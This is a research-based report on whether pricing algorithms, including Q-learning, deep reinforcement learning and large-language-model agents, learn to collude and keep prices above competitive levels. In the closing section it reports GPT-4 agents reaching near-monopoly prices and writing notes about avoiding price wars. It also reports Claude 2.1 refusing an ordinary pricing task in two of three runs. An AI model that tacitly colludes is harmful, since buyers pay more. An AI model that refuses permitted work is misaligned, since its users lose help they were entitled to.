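Calvano and colleagues' 2023 paper addresses some of the same objections as the audit, which came three years later. It compares two ways of exploring prices in a market with identical products, a cost of 1 and a monopoly price of 2. In Asker and colleagues' method, high starting estimates lead the program through the prices. The other method, which Calvano and colleagues used in their own experiments, explores randomly from neutral starting estimates.

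With random exploration, memoryless programs almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest price above cost. Programs with memory also competed when they put little weight on the future, but earned more than 80 percent of monopoly profit when they put enough weight on it. With high starting estimates, prices were high even when programs had no memory or put little weight on the future. Calvano and colleagues infer that random exploration produces genuine collusion, because with it high prices appear only when punishment could work.

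Lopes de Moraes and De Losso kept the discount factor at 0.95 throughout their audit, so it does not answer this argument. But a higher discount factor also makes undercutting harder to learn. In the standard market, undercutting a rival at the monopoly price adds 0.075 to this period's profit. For a program with a discount factor of zero, that is a 22 percent gain. At 0.95, total discounted profit is about 6.7, so the same 0.075 is a gain of only 1.1 percent, which a small error in estimated future profit can hide. Spurious collusion could therefore also increase with the discount factor.

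The memoryless programs might help separate the two explanations, but researchers disagree about the result. Lambin (2024), in *Less than meets the eye*, reports that programs without memory also reach supracompetitive prices in Calvano and colleagues' original market. He attributes both the high prices and the apparent punishment to programs that experiment at the same time and are slow to revise what they learn. Both findings could be correct. When products are identical, undercutting roughly doubles a seller's sales, so a program can easily detect the gain. The gain is much smaller and easier to miss in the original market, where the products differ.

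As for punished price increases, Calvano and colleagues reply that some textbook strategies also punish any departure from the agreed price, up or down. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept this, but Calvano and colleagues find it puzzling that programs learn such strategies by trial and error.

Newer evidence also supports their view. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) uses a market simple enough for readers to understand the programs' strategies. Its Q-learning programs learned to punish price cuts, and the most successful learned "win-stay, lose-shift", which means keeping a price after a good result and changing it after a bad one.

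The defense partly succeeds. Rivals do respond to a price cut, and their response makes a single cut unprofitable in most pairs. But this does not show that undercutting is unprofitable for a seller that plans several periods ahead, and in economic theory a punishment has to deter that seller too.

### What each explanation predicts

If high prices come from poor learning, a firm with better software can profit by undercutting its rivals, and prices should fall as such software spreads. Abada and colleagues found that some more sophisticated programs exploit Q-learning programs in this way. These included actor-critic programs, which use one neural network to choose actions and another to evaluate them. They also competed when matched with each other. A manager who deliberately chose a crude program over a better one might therefore be trying to collude. But more advanced software does not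 guarantee lower prices. Calvano and colleagues cite simulations by the economist Kevin Frick in which actor-critic programs learned genuine collusion, and faster than Q-learning programs did.

More data does not reliably fix the problem either. In the simulations of Hansen and colleagues, cleaner data kept the sellers' price tests correlated. More of the same data would not help those sellers, who need to account for rivals' prices or choose some test prices at random.

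The explanations also imply different reactions when one seller changes its price by accident:

| Why prices are where they are | Rivals' reaction to an accidental cut | Rivals' reaction to an accidental rise | Would planned undercutting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary competition | Small cut, if any | Small rise, if any | No |
| Punishment that deters | Sharp cut, then recovery | Depends on the strategy | No |
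| Q-learning pairs in the audit | Sharp cut, then recovery | Sharp cut, then recovery | Usually |
| Memoryless learners stuck at high prices | None until their own sales change their estimates | None until their own sales change their estimates | Yes |

A sharp, temporary response to a price cut would therefore not be enough on its own to show deterrence in field data. Accidental price increases are more informative, because a competitor normally has no reason to cut its price sharply when a rival becomes more expensive. If it did, that would suggest it uses software like the simulated Q-learning programs. The last column is the most important for distinguishing genuine from spurious collusion, but filling it in requires estimates of demand and of how rivals would respond.

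Correlated price tests should make sellers' prices move together most closely where demand is steady. Hansen and colleagues looked for this pattern in Amazon prices for 830 products from 2014 and 2015. The two leading sellers' prices were almost perfectly correlated for many products and barely correlated for many others. The leading sellers charged significantly more relative to other sellers where demand seemed steadiest, judging by the flow of new reviews. Hansen and colleagues do not attribute this to correlated tests, because they could not observe the sellers' software or costs. A repricer that matches a rival's price would also produce a correlation close to one.

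An investigator who has access to the software but checks only whether it uses rivals' prices can miss collusion. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) shows that programs can sustain high prices by punishing themselves after their own price cuts, without observing the rival. A better test is to run a frozen copy of the program against many planned sequences of price cuts and calculate whether any of them would have been profitable.

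## Checking the training time

A session of Calvano and colleagues' experiment takes a few seconds of computer time because simulated buyers respond instantly. A program learning in a real market has to wait for customers after every price it tries.

At the midpoint of the settings that Calvano and colleagues tried, the programs took 850,000 periods on average to settle. In their main experiment, exploration fades two and a half times more slowly, and Luo and colleagues put the settling time at about 1.5 million periods. With little exploration, the programs settled after about 400,000 periods.

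| Periods until the programs settle | One price a day | One price an hour | One price a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 (little exploration) | 1,100 years | 46 years | 9 months |
| 850,000 (midpoint of the settings) | 2,300 years | 97 years | 1.6 years |
| 1.5 million (main experiment) | 4,100 years | 171 years | 2.9 years |

The programs spend much of this time charging random prices. In the main experiment, the share of prices set at random halves about every 173,000 periods (ln 2 / 0.000004), or 20 years of hourly pricing. A store that repriced every hour on this schedule would still set 97 percent of its prices at random after one year and 70 percent after ten.

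Repricing every minute doesn't get around the long training time, because a period has to be long enough for customers to react to the new price, as Kevin Frick points out in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*. In the main simulation, profit follows exactly from the demand formula. Real shoppers arrive one at a time and some buy by chance, so shorter periods give a program more observations but less information in each. Suppose both sellers charge 1.78 in the standard market and one of them cuts its price by a single step, to 1.74. Its expected profit rises by about 4 percent. If shoppers choose at random in the proportions the formula gives, the seller needs nearly 8,000 of them at each price before that gain reaches two standard errors. Few sellers see that many potential customers for one product in a day, let alone a minute.

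### Why Q-learning is slow

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) argue in *Artificial Collusion* that faster computers would not help, because the delay comes from how Q-learning uses its data. They reduce the standard market to two prices, the competitive and the monopoly price, which leaves only 256 possible pairs of strategies, few enough to check them all.

Exploration is one cause of the delay. A rival that prices at random cannot reward or punish anyone, so the best reply is to charge the low price every time. "Win-stay, lose-shift", the only collusive strategy in this small market that recovers from a stray price cut, becomes an equilibrium once exploration falls below 29 percent. If exploration faded as slowly as in Calvano and colleagues' main experiment, reaching that level would take about 308,000 periods, or 35 years of hourly prices.

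After that, the outcome still depends on chance. Both programs have to charge the high price at the same moment, usually several times, and one must not stop charging it before the other has learned its value. These coincidences become rarer as exploration fades. Den Boer and colleagues ran the two-price market 1,000 times with exploration fading 25 times faster than in the main experiment. In 41 percent of runs both programs learned win-stay, lose-shift, and in another 2 percent both learned to punish a price cut forever. In about 53 percent, the programs ended with strategies that did not form any kind of equilibrium.

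Collusion becomes less likely when the programs' exploration fades faster. When it faded another ten times faster, win-stay, lose-shift became possible after 1,231 periods instead of 12,309, but the share of runs that reached a collusive equilibrium fell from 46 to 16 percent. A further tenfold increase in speed reduced that share to 1 percent.

### What a firm would gain by waiting

Den Boer and colleagues also argue that collusion emerges too late to matter to the firm. With a discount factor of 0.95, everything a firm earns after the first 165 periods adds less than 0.1 percent to its total discounted profit. By that measure, the high profits Calvano and colleagues report after several hundred thousand periods are worth almost nothing to the firms.

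However, the number 165 depends heavily on the discount factor. A firm that reprices every hour and discounts by 5 percent each time values a dollar of profit next week at less than a fiftieth of a cent. Real firms are far more patient. Den Boer and colleagues note that a discount factor of 0.9999 fits daily pricing at an annual interest rate of 3.7 percent, which extends the horizon to 84,516 periods, or 231 years. At that interest rate, if profits are steady, about 3 percent of a firm's total discounted profit comes after the first 97 years, the training time with hourly repricing, and 94 percent comes after the first 1.6 years, the training time with repricing every minute. The training-time argument is therefore strong against hourly repricing and weak against repricing every minute, provided that each minute brings enough customers.

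In the two-price market, the share of Q-learning runs that reach a collusive equilibrium falls toward zero as the discount factor approaches one, even when exploration fades more slowly. A simulation with a realistically high discount factor may therefore need a different algorithm.

### Two firms with the same program

The simulated sellers use the same algorithm, with the same settings and list of prices, and start at the same time. The later version of *Artificial Collusion*, accepted by *Management Science*, concludes that this much synchronization "suggests the need for an explicit cartel agreement". That seems too strong, because two firms could buy the same product and keep its default settings without communicating. In the 2022 version, den Boer and colleagues expected the results to hold if each firm chose its own learning and exploration rates within natural limits, but they were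 less sure about different starting times.

The list of prices is a more awkward assumption, because Calvano and colleagues built it from the competitive and monopoly prices, which a real firm does not know. Most of the prices on it are above the competitive level. Two sellers that picked from it at random would each earn 0.280 per period on average, about halfway from competitive to monopoly profit. If the list were centred on the competitive price, they would each earn 0.172, more than a fifth below competitive profit. How much a firm gains or loses during the long exploration phase therefore depends on the experimenter's choice of list.

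To test whether a firm would choose Q-learning, Den Boer and colleagues matched it against Exp3, a standard bandit method that ignores rivals' prices and favors the prices that have earned most so far. They scored each program on its discounted profit from the first period onward, again with 0 for competition and 1 for monopoly. At a discount factor of 0.9999, a seller facing a Q-learning rival could raise its score from 0.49 to 0.62 by switching to Exp3, and the rival's score then fell to 0.26. But even at the end of the comparison's 84,516 periods, a Q-learning program still sets 71 percent of its prices at random, so Exp3 was mostly beating a seller that had barely begun to use what it had learned. The result shows that long exploration costs a seller substantial profit, but it doesn't show how Exp3 would fare against a fully trained program.

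Den Boer and colleagues list five conditions that a simulation should meet before anyone treats its algorithm as a practical cartel risk:

- Demand varies at random.
- The firms do not know the demand function, and do not use it to choose which prices to try.
- The gain from collusion shows up in the firms' actual objective, such as total discounted profit.
- The firms do not start their programs at a coordinated moment.
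- The algorithm also does well against reasonable competitive algorithms.

They consider the last condition the most important. A program that always charges the monopoly price earns high profits against a copy of itself, but any other rival can undercut it. To be worth using, a colluding program probably needs one routine for colluding, another for competing, and a way to work out which one suits its rival.

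Meylahn and den Boer (2022), in *Learning to Collude in a Pricing Duopoly*, built such a program from Kiefer–Wolfowitz recursions, a method that tests small price changes and moves in the direction that improves the result. They derived mathematical bounds on the prices and revenues it leads to, both when two sellers use it independently and when only one does. The objection that Q-learning is too slow therefore does not apply to every algorithm that could learn to collude. Unlike Q-learning, this program was designed to collude where possible, so an investigator who read the code could find the routine that does so. Den Boer and colleagues advise competition authorities to build up the expertise to look for it.

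### Faster learners

Q-learning keeps its estimates in a table and treats prices of 1.74 and 1.78 as unrelated options. Frick replaced the table with neural networks, which apply what they learn about one price to nearby prices. His method, soft actor-critic, also explores more where its estimates are uncertain, and it maximizes average profit, which avoids the problem with discount factors. In 100 runs of the standard two-seller market, Frick trained the programs for 50,000 periods, which is still nearly six years if prices are set hourly, or five weeks if they are set every minute.

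Faster learning came with weaker results. The average profit gain was about 30 percent, less than the 40 percent that *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* reports for sellers who price at random. Frick then forced each program to undercut its rival for one period, and the cut was unprofitable in 36 percent of cases. On its own, that figure is weak evidence of learned punishment, because it was 41 percent after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level and undercutting could gain little. The better evidence comes from individual runs in which prices were high, the rival responded to a cut by lowering its own price, and both prices then rose again. Where undercutting was profitable, the gain was typically only hundredths of a percent. With four sellers, it took about 100,000 periods before punishments made a sizable share of price cuts unprofitable.

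Another neural-network method, proximal policy optimization, was much quicker, the fastest in these simulations. Its profit gains passed 80 percent in about 5,000 periods, or seven months if prices are set hourly. Its programs charged high prices whatever the rival did, so a rival that noticed could have undercut them without being punished. While the high prices lasted, buyers would pay as much as they would under collusion.

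### Training before deployment

A firm could avoid years of random prices by training its program in a simulator first. Den Boer and colleagues object that a pricing program has to learn what customers want, and it can learn that only from customers. A Go program, by contrast, can train against itself because the rules of the game are known.

Recorded sales can supply some of the training data. In *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025), a newcomer to a simulated market first stores 4,000 observations of the existing market, which would take less than six months at one observation an hour. It then learns from a mixture of those and its own recent experience, relying more on recent experience when its profit drops. The newcomer coped well when the incumbent seller suddenly changed its pricing. But records from a settled market contain few unusual prices, so they are little help in predicting how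 a rival would react to one.

The rival is the harder part to simulate. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, trained pairs of Q-learning programs in a market based on Calvano and colleagues' and then matched programs from different pairs. In some tests the pairs' training differed only in its random starting point, and in others the demand conditions differed too. With their strategies frozen, the programs consistently stopped colluding and prices fell to the competitive level, because each had learned to collude with one particular partner.

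When Calvano and colleagues re-matched their programs and let them keep learning, the programs recovered most of their profit gain. Luo and colleagues put the time this took at roughly 40,000 periods, which is four and a half years if the programs set one price an hour, or four weeks if they set one a minute. Eschenbaum and colleagues also found that continued learning restores collusion, but they doubt that firms could wait for it.

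Eschenbaum and colleagues found a way to make collusion continue when programs faced rivals they hadn't trained with. When each program could see only its own last price and not its rival's, it had to learn a simpler pricing pattern, which often sustained collusion with new rivals too. Firms would have to settle on this restriction before training. The researchers conclude that competition authorities should worry more about how firms coordinate the design of their programs than about what the programs do in the market. Firms might coordinate without a secret meeting if the industry's pricing specialists know each other's work or if the firms buy from the same supplier.

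Luo and colleagues asked whether firms would choose pretrained programs that collude. In their simulations, each firm picks a type of pretrained program and a rule for how it adapts once it meets its rival. The researchers then looked for combinations in which neither firm would gain by choosing differently. When the sellers' costs were equal, every kind of algorithm they tried had at least one such combination that led to collusion. For Q-learning, collusion weakened when the programs had less time together and when they started with pessimistic estimates of future profit. Unequal costs suppressed it substantially. In Calvano and colleagues' experiment, where the programs had trained together and their owners had no other software to choose from, unequal costs lowered the profit gain only modestly.

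Pretraining therefore weakens the objection about time without removing it. Most of the random pricing can happen in a simulator, but each program must still reach a common price with a rival it has not trained against. How long that takes depends on how similar the programs and the firms are.

### Slow learning by choice

*Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) shows that a firm may prefer its pricing program to learn slowly, which this report has so far treated as a defect that firms would want to fix. In the paper's model, two sellers choose between a high and a low price, and each seller's program gradually shifts toward whichever earns more at the moment. The low price always earns more, so both programs are certain to end up charging it. Each firm chooses only how fast its program learns, aiming to earn as much as possible along the way.

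A program that learns faster starts undercutting sooner, which is profitable, but the best learning speed also depends on how this affects the rival's program. If the rival gains more from cutting its price against a low-price seller than against a high-price one, a fast learner speeds up the rival too and shortens the period of high prices for both. In one numerical example, a firm whose rival learns at a rate of 1 does best by learning slightly slower, at a rate of about 0.91. If the rival gains more from cutting its price against a high-price seller, both firms want to learn as fast as they can.

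The standard simulated market meets the condition for restraint. When sellers can choose only the competitive or the monopoly price, switching to the competitive price earns a seller an extra 0.030 per period if its rival charges the monopoly price and 0.105 if its rival charges the competitive price. The condition is necessary but not sufficient for both sellers to settle on moderate speeds.

Slow learning may therefore leave buyers paying high prices for a long time, because the programs have not yet learned to compete. But the model does not support the prediction that Calvano and colleagues' programs will learn to collude. Its prices start high and fall, whereas learned collusion should make prices drift upwards after the early, erratic phase. Researchers could distinguish the two with field data that track prices from the day of adoption.

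### Which systems the objection reaches

The objection is decisive against Q-learning programs that two firms install untrained and use to set prices daily or hourly. These programs would have to train for decades or longer in a market that stayed the same. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) finds no evidence that Q-learning is widespread in commercial pricing, so few firms may run such programs.

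The objection that training takes too long is much weaker for large online sellers that can change prices every minute and have enough traffic to learn from each change. An actor-critic program might need only weeks or months to train for these sellers. Programs that firms pretrain on similar data, or buy from the same supplier, could need even less time, though nobody has shown this in a real market.

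The objection about training time does not apply to some software. A repricer follows its rule from the first day, and a language model can set prices without any training in the market. Programs that reach high prices by mistake can also do so quickly. One pair in Asker and colleagues' simulation needed little more than a thousand periods, or about six weeks if prices change hourly.

Researchers who know how often a firm reprices can use these figures to rule out some explanations for a price rise. A program that reprices hourly sets about 8,800 prices a year. If margins rise after about a year, as they did at German gasoline stations, neither Q-learning from scratch nor Frick's actor-critic programs would have had time to learn to punish price cuts. Pretrained software, a fixed rule or a fast learner that simply prices high would all fit the timing.

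## Checking whether the simulated market resembles the real one

Q-learning is guaranteed to find the best strategy only in a stationary environment, where charging the same price in the same situation always has the same expected consequences. Two programs that learn together never have such an environment, because each keeps changing what the other's prices earn. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) similarly notes that the theory behind online learning methods in general assumes a random process that does not react to the learner.

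In the simulations, each program's environment eventually becomes stable, because once both programs have settled and stopped exploring, each faces a fixed strategy in a market with fixed demand and costs. In real markets, demand, costs, products and rivals keep changing. Even the fast learners in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, revised October 2026) set prices in a market with fixed demand, constant costs, unlimited stock and no new competitors.

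### A settled pair when demand changes

Suppose two Q-learning programs have settled at a price of 1.78 in the standard market. Each earns 0.322 per period and estimates the value of staying at that price as 6.45. After exploration ends, one buyer in ten leaves the market. Every possible profit falls by a tenth, so the competitive and monopoly prices don't change, and well-informed sellers would have no reason to change their prices.

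The programs' tables record past prices but not demand, so a smaller market can give them a reason to undercut. At first they keep charging 1.78 and earn 0.290. Each period lowers the estimate for that price by about 0.005, while the estimates for all other prices still date from the larger market. If the estimate for undercutting at 1.66 is 6.43, as in the earlier example, it is the highest after five periods, and the program undercuts. Its estimates for other prices are also about a tenth too high, so whatever it tries next also tends to earn less than estimated. The high starting estimates in Asker and colleagues' simulations had a similar effect.

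If the number of buyers had risen by a tenth instead, the estimate for 1.78 would have risen too, and no other price's estimate could have overtaken it. The pair would stay at 1.78 indefinitely, even if the change had made a higher price more profitable. Settled Q-learning programs should therefore react to changes that lower their profits but not to changes that raise them. This follows from the updating formula, but it is not an experimental result.

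The experiments closest to a test of changing demand change the rival instead. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched programs from different pairs, with learning switched off, the average price fell from 67 to 13 percent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. Calvano and colleagues' re-matched programs recovered most of their profit gain, but this would take four and a half years if the programs set prices hourly, and demand in many markets shifts several times over that period. A change in demand may disrupt collusion less than a new rival does, though, because the rival's strategy stays the same.

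### Random demand, random costs and hidden rivals

A market with random demand can still be stationary. If demand is high or low with the same odds in every period, each price keeps the same expected profit, and a program can learn that profit by averaging. Most experiments with random demand keep these odds fixed, so they test whether programs can cope with noise, not with lasting change.

Programs cope with noise fairly well. In Calvano and colleagues' pricing experiment, moderate noise lowered the profit gain only slightly. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, made the problem harder by hiding what the rival had done. Two sellers choose how much to produce, and the market price equals a demand level of 290 or 310, with equal odds, minus their combined output. If the price falls by 20, either demand was low or the rival produced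 20 units more. The average profit gains were:

| What each program observes | Fixed demand | Random demand |
|---|---|---|
| Both sellers' past output | 84% | 80% |
| Only the past market price | 90% | 76% |

When demand was fixed, hiding the rival's output raised the profit gain, perhaps because the programs had a smaller table to fill. Random demand lowered the profit gain by 13 points when the rival's output was hidden and by 4 points when it was visible, so uncertainty about the rival accounts for about 9 points of the drop. With demand levels from 250 to 350, it accounts for about 18 points by the same calculation, but the profit gain was still 72 percent.

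When the price was low, the programs produced more, whether the rival or weak demand had caused it, and they cut back as the price recovered. If real sellers behaved like this, researchers would see occasional price wars that no seller had started. As in the earlier pricing experiment, the test for punishment tracked the response to a single forced deviation, so it cannot show whether a planned series of deviations would be profitable.

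Calvano and colleagues also ran a check that comes closer to lasting change, in which demand had a correlation of 90 percent from one period to the next. The profit gain was about 86 percent. But demand still switches every 20 periods on average at that correlation, so the programs go through tens of thousands of switches in training, practice they would not get for a recession or a new competing product.

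There is less evidence on random costs. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (Ye, 2025) cites a 2021 simulation by Ballestero in which sellers take turns setting prices, costs vary at random and the programs still collude. Lasting cost changes are a more practical problem. In the standard market, a rise in cost from 1 to 1.10 lifts the competitive price from 1.47 to 1.56, but a program whose only input is past prices gets no direct information about the cost change. A gasoline station could hardly use such a program, because wholesale prices change from day to day. Its software would need to take costs as an input, which enlarges the table, or choose a markup instead of a price.

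### When sellers can forecast demand

Much commercial pricing software forecasts demand. Miklós-Thal and Tucker (2024), in *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, summarize their theory that better forecasts can make collusion harder, because each seller can use them to see when undercutting would be most profitable.

In Ye's simulations, two sellers offer an identical product that costs nothing to make. At price p, buyers want 6 − p units in a slump and 10 − p in a boom, and they all buy from the cheaper seller. Slumps and booms are equally likely. If both sellers charge the monopoly price, they split the market, and either could roughly double its profit by charging slightly less.

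| | Slump | Boom | No forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly price | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Each seller's profit | 4.5 | 12.5 | 8 on average |
| Extra profit from undercutting once | 4.5 | 12.5 | 8 on average |

Suppose that any undercutting drives the price to zero for good. Without forecasts, a seller that undercuts gains 8 once and loses 8 in every later period, so the monopoly price holds if the discount factor δ is at least 0.5. With perfect forecasts, the sellers average 8.5 per period, but the temptation in a boom is 12.5. Monopoly prices then hold only if

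12.5 ≤ 8.5 × δ / (1 − δ), or δ ≥ 0.60

At a discount factor of 0.55, sellers without forecasts can therefore keep the price at 4. Sellers with forecasts can charge 3 in a slump, but they have to lower the boom price to about 1.71 to make undercutting unprofitable. They earn an average profit of 5.8, compared with 8 without forecasts, and buyers pay less in both slumps and booms. At a discount factor of 0.95, forecasts help the sellers, who can charge 3 in a slump and 5 in a boom and earn 8.5 on average.

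The effect therefore depends on sellers being fairly impatient. If interest were the only reason to discount future profit, a firm's discount factor would be well above 0.60 even if its rival took a year to respond to a price cut. A firm might be less patient if it expects its product to become obsolete soon. But the theory offers little reassurance about two sellers that reprice daily and watch each other's prices.

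Ye tested Q-learning programs that could see current demand in this market. At discount factors of roughly 0.70 to 0.85, the most common outcome was a lower price in booms than in slumps. The theory predicts this pattern only at discount factors below 0.583. At 0.96, 49 percent of sessions ended with the same price in booms and slumps. That price averaged 2.66, and sellers in those sessions earned 81 percent of monopoly profit.

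When only one seller could see demand, prices ended up low in both situations, because the other seller's program treated low prices during booms as undercutting and started price wars. A field study of forecasting software should therefore check whether rivals have similar forecasts.

### More sellers, new sellers and more prices

In Calvano and colleagues' experiment, the profit gain shrank with each extra seller. *Who Leads and Who Collects* points out that nearly all the literature covers markets with only two sellers, although theory and experiments with human subjects suggest that collusion is harder with more sellers.

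Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues (2024), in *By Fair Means or Foul*, found no such decline. Their neural-network programs kept prices high with three sellers and with five, and hiding rivals' prices made little difference. But the study uses a price one cent above cost as its competitive benchmark, including in versions where some buyers don't go to the cheapest seller. Sellers in those versions have some market power without coordinating, so part of the measured gain is not collusion. The benchmark is right when all buyers go to the cheapest seller. Prices stayed high in that version too, though they varied more and profits were lower. Calvano and colleagues calculated a separate benchmark for each market, so their results are better evidence on the effect of the number of sellers.

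Random entry and exit by an outside seller weakened collusion even more. The programs ended up playing best responses to each other in fewer than 10 percent of sessions, compared with about half in the main experiment. If prices were set hourly, the outside seller would stay for an average of six weeks in one version and 14 months in the other. This seller entered and left throughout the programs' training, so a competitor that first appears after training could disrupt them more.

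Finer price grids also lower the profit gain, but the two estimates for 100 prices differ by a factor of about two. Frick's programs can choose any price within a range, and their average gain was lower still. However, they learn differently from Q-learning programs, which could also explain the lower gain.

### Limited stock and selling seasons

Airlines and hotels have a fixed stock to sell by a fixed date. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi, 2024) added both features to the standard market. Each of two sellers has 8,800 units for a season of 20 periods, and 1,000 potential buyers arrive in each period.

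The stock limit alone raises the competitive price from 1.47 to 1.69, because a seller that undercuts has too little stock to serve all the customers it attracts. The monopoly price stays at 1.92. If the sellers have only enough stock to meet demand at the monopoly price, the competitive and monopoly prices are the same. A researcher who ignored stock limits could therefore mistake scarcity for collusion, which is also a risk with apartment rents.

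In theory, a known end date should prevent collusion altogether. Nobody can punish a price cut in the last period, so both sellers compete then. They therefore have nothing to lose by undercutting one period earlier, and the same reasoning applies to every period before that. Yet programs that used deep Q-networks (DQN), which replace the Q-learning table with a neural network, still raised prices together early in the season and undercut each other only near the end. They scored 0.23 on an index similar to the profit gain, while programs that used proximal policy optimization (PPO) scored 0.43. The programs colluded more when seasons were longer and less when stocks were smaller.

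The evidence of punishment is weak. When Friedrich and colleagues forced a DQN program to cut its price once, the rival reacted only slightly and the program that cut its price broke even over the season. The DQN programs also trained for 50,000 seasons, compared with 1,000 for the PPO programs. On a route with one flight a day, that would be 137 years for DQN and under three years for PPO.

A capacity limit had the opposite effect on PPO in another experiment. Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulated two sellers of an identical product and found that capping how much each could supply raised the profit gain from about 0 to 0.34. Their market has no season and no stock to run down, so the two results may not contradict each other, but the general effect of capacity remains uncertain.

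### Sellers with different programs

In most simulations, both sellers use the same program. Deng and colleagues also tested mixed pairs in the standard market. They fixed the strategy of a trained Q-learning program and then trained a DQN or PPO program against it. The Q-learning program kept charging 1.75 to 1.80, while the other program settled at about 1.60. The other program earned more than it would have from sharing the monopoly profit, and the Q-learning program earned roughly the competitive profit. Buyers paid less than if both sellers had charged 1.75 or more, but both prices were still well above the competitive price of 1.47.

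When Deng and colleagues had DQN compete against PPO, the outcome depended on the training setup. In one setup, PPO priced near the competitive level while DQN's price rose toward the monopoly level. In the other, both charged similar prices. Deng and colleagues conclude that a mix of algorithms tends to make high prices less likely, whereas *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) concludes that unequal pricing technology can increase collusion. Xu's experiment supports the second view, since a Q-learning program and a simple repricer ended up at or near the monopoly price. A mix of algorithms therefore doesn't prevent high prices by itself, and the result depends on which algorithms compete.

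Results for PPO differ across experiments even when both sellers use it. In the standard market, its profit gain was about 0 in Deng and colleagues' study and above 80 percent in Frick's. Training details might explain such a gap. Friedrich and colleagues found that training PPO on several parallel copies of the market, a common way to save time, could lead to competitive prices. An investigator who knows only that a firm uses PPO therefore can't predict whether its prices will be high.

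### How the simplifications compare

None of these experiments takes its demand and costs from a real market. Friedrich and colleagues had airlines in mind but used the standard market's cost and quality values. Most of the studies also relax only one or two assumptions at a time, so a market that combines four sellers, frequent entry and 100 possible prices could be more competitive than any single result suggests.

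Two gasoline stations in a small town probably come closest to the simulated market. They sell nearly the same product, display their prices, seldom run out and rarely face a new competitor, though their costs change constantly. Online marketplaces have visible prices and frequent repricing, but sellers come and go, and buyers may look at only a few offers. Hotels, airlines and apartment buildings resemble the simulated market less because their capacity is fixed in the short run.

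| Simplification | What happens to prices without it | Strength of the evidence | Where it is nearly true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand does not vary at random | Slightly lower | Good for Q-learning | Everyday goods with steady sales |
| Costs do not vary at random | Still high, by an unknown amount | Weak | Digital goods |
| Demand and costs never change for good | Disrupted, then uncertain | Weak, mostly inferred from re-matched programs | Mature products with stable input costs |
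| Sellers cannot forecast demand | Lower if sellers are impatient, otherwise mixed | Theory and one simulation study | Markets without predictable peaks |
| Sellers can observe their rivals | Slightly lower | Fair | Gasoline stations, online marketplaces |
| There are only two sellers | Usually lower | Fair, with one contrary study | Small-town gasoline, some air routes |
| No seller enters or leaves | Lower | Fair, from one study with a large effect | Gasoline stations |
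| Sellers choose from 15 prices | Lower | Good on direction, poor on size | Shops with a few fixed price points |
| Stock is unlimited and has no sell-by date | The competitive price rises, and collusion may weaken | Conflicting | Digital goods, gasoline |
| Sellers use the same program | Depends on the pairing | Conflicting | Sellers that share a software supplier |

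## Checking the experiments with language-model agents

A large language model can set prices without training in the market, because it has already learned about prices and competition from text. The prices it sets depend on which model a firm uses, how the firm words the instructions and what market data the firm supplies.

### How a language model sets a price

Most of this research builds on a design from Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. In every period, a program sends each seller's model a text, or prompt, with five parts:

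- a goal in everyday language, which is to maximise the user's profit in the long run
- the cost of one unit and a price that no customer would exceed
- the last 100 periods of market history, with both sellers' prices and the agent's own sales and profit
- the plans and insights that the model wrote down in the previous period
- a template for the reply, which asks for observations, new notes and a price

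The notes are the agent's only memory apart from the price history. As the only seller in a market, GPT-4 reached the monopoly price in all 12 runs with its notes and in 6 of 12 without them. The prompt leaves out the demand formula and does not mention collusion, retaliation or the fact that the rival is also a program. The agents can communicate only through their prices.

### Two prompts, two price levels

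Fish and colleagues first tested five models as lone sellers, and only GPT-4 (the 0613 version) found the monopoly price. Claude 2.1 refused the task in two of its three runs, once because its advice "could potentially manipulate prices or take advantage of consumers".

They then put two GPT-4 agents in the standard market for 300 periods and measured prices and profits over the last 50. They ran this 21 times with each of two prompts. In the first, they warned the agents against "actions which undermine profitability". In the second, they encouraged the agents to experiment and pointed out that pricing below a competitor usually leads to more sales.

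With the second prompt, the average price was 1.69 and the profit gain was about 55 percent. With the first, prices were much higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits were close to the monopoly level. Agents with either prompt answered "yes" every time the researchers asked whether a lower price would sell more, so the second prompt did not give them knowledge they lacked.

Prices also stayed above the competitive level when demand varied at random, when one product was better and when each seller had a different prompt. In that last case, the seller with the undercutting prompt earned more. Telling the agents to prefer earlier profits left the average price at 1.69, although in theory less patient sellers should find it harder to collude.

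In February 2026 the researchers repeated the first prompt with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, but the profit gain was about 43 percent. Two sellers who both charged 1.79 in every period would have a profit gain of about 89 percent, so prices must have varied widely.

In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. The first prompt again led to higher prices, which were above the competitive level but exceeded the monopoly price in only about 5 percent of runs. With the second prompt, which differed by only a few sentences, the average price was below the competitive level.

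### Price wars in the agents' notes

Fish and colleagues looked for an explanation in the agents' notes. Of the 88,419 sentences in the plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were about avoiding one. Agents given the first prompt wrote 60 percent of these.

The text an agent writes may not determine its price, so the researchers ran a further test. They reset the runs to points between periods 2 and 13, replaced one agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its insights and had it choose a price again. On average, its price was 0.039 higher than in the original run, an increase equal to about 9 percent of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. A sentence about undercutting lowered the price by 0.038. The researchers erased the insights in both versions, so erasing them cannot by itself explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

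This is good evidence that the notes affect prices. But the test covers only the first few periods, so it does not show that concern about price wars keeps prices high once they have settled.

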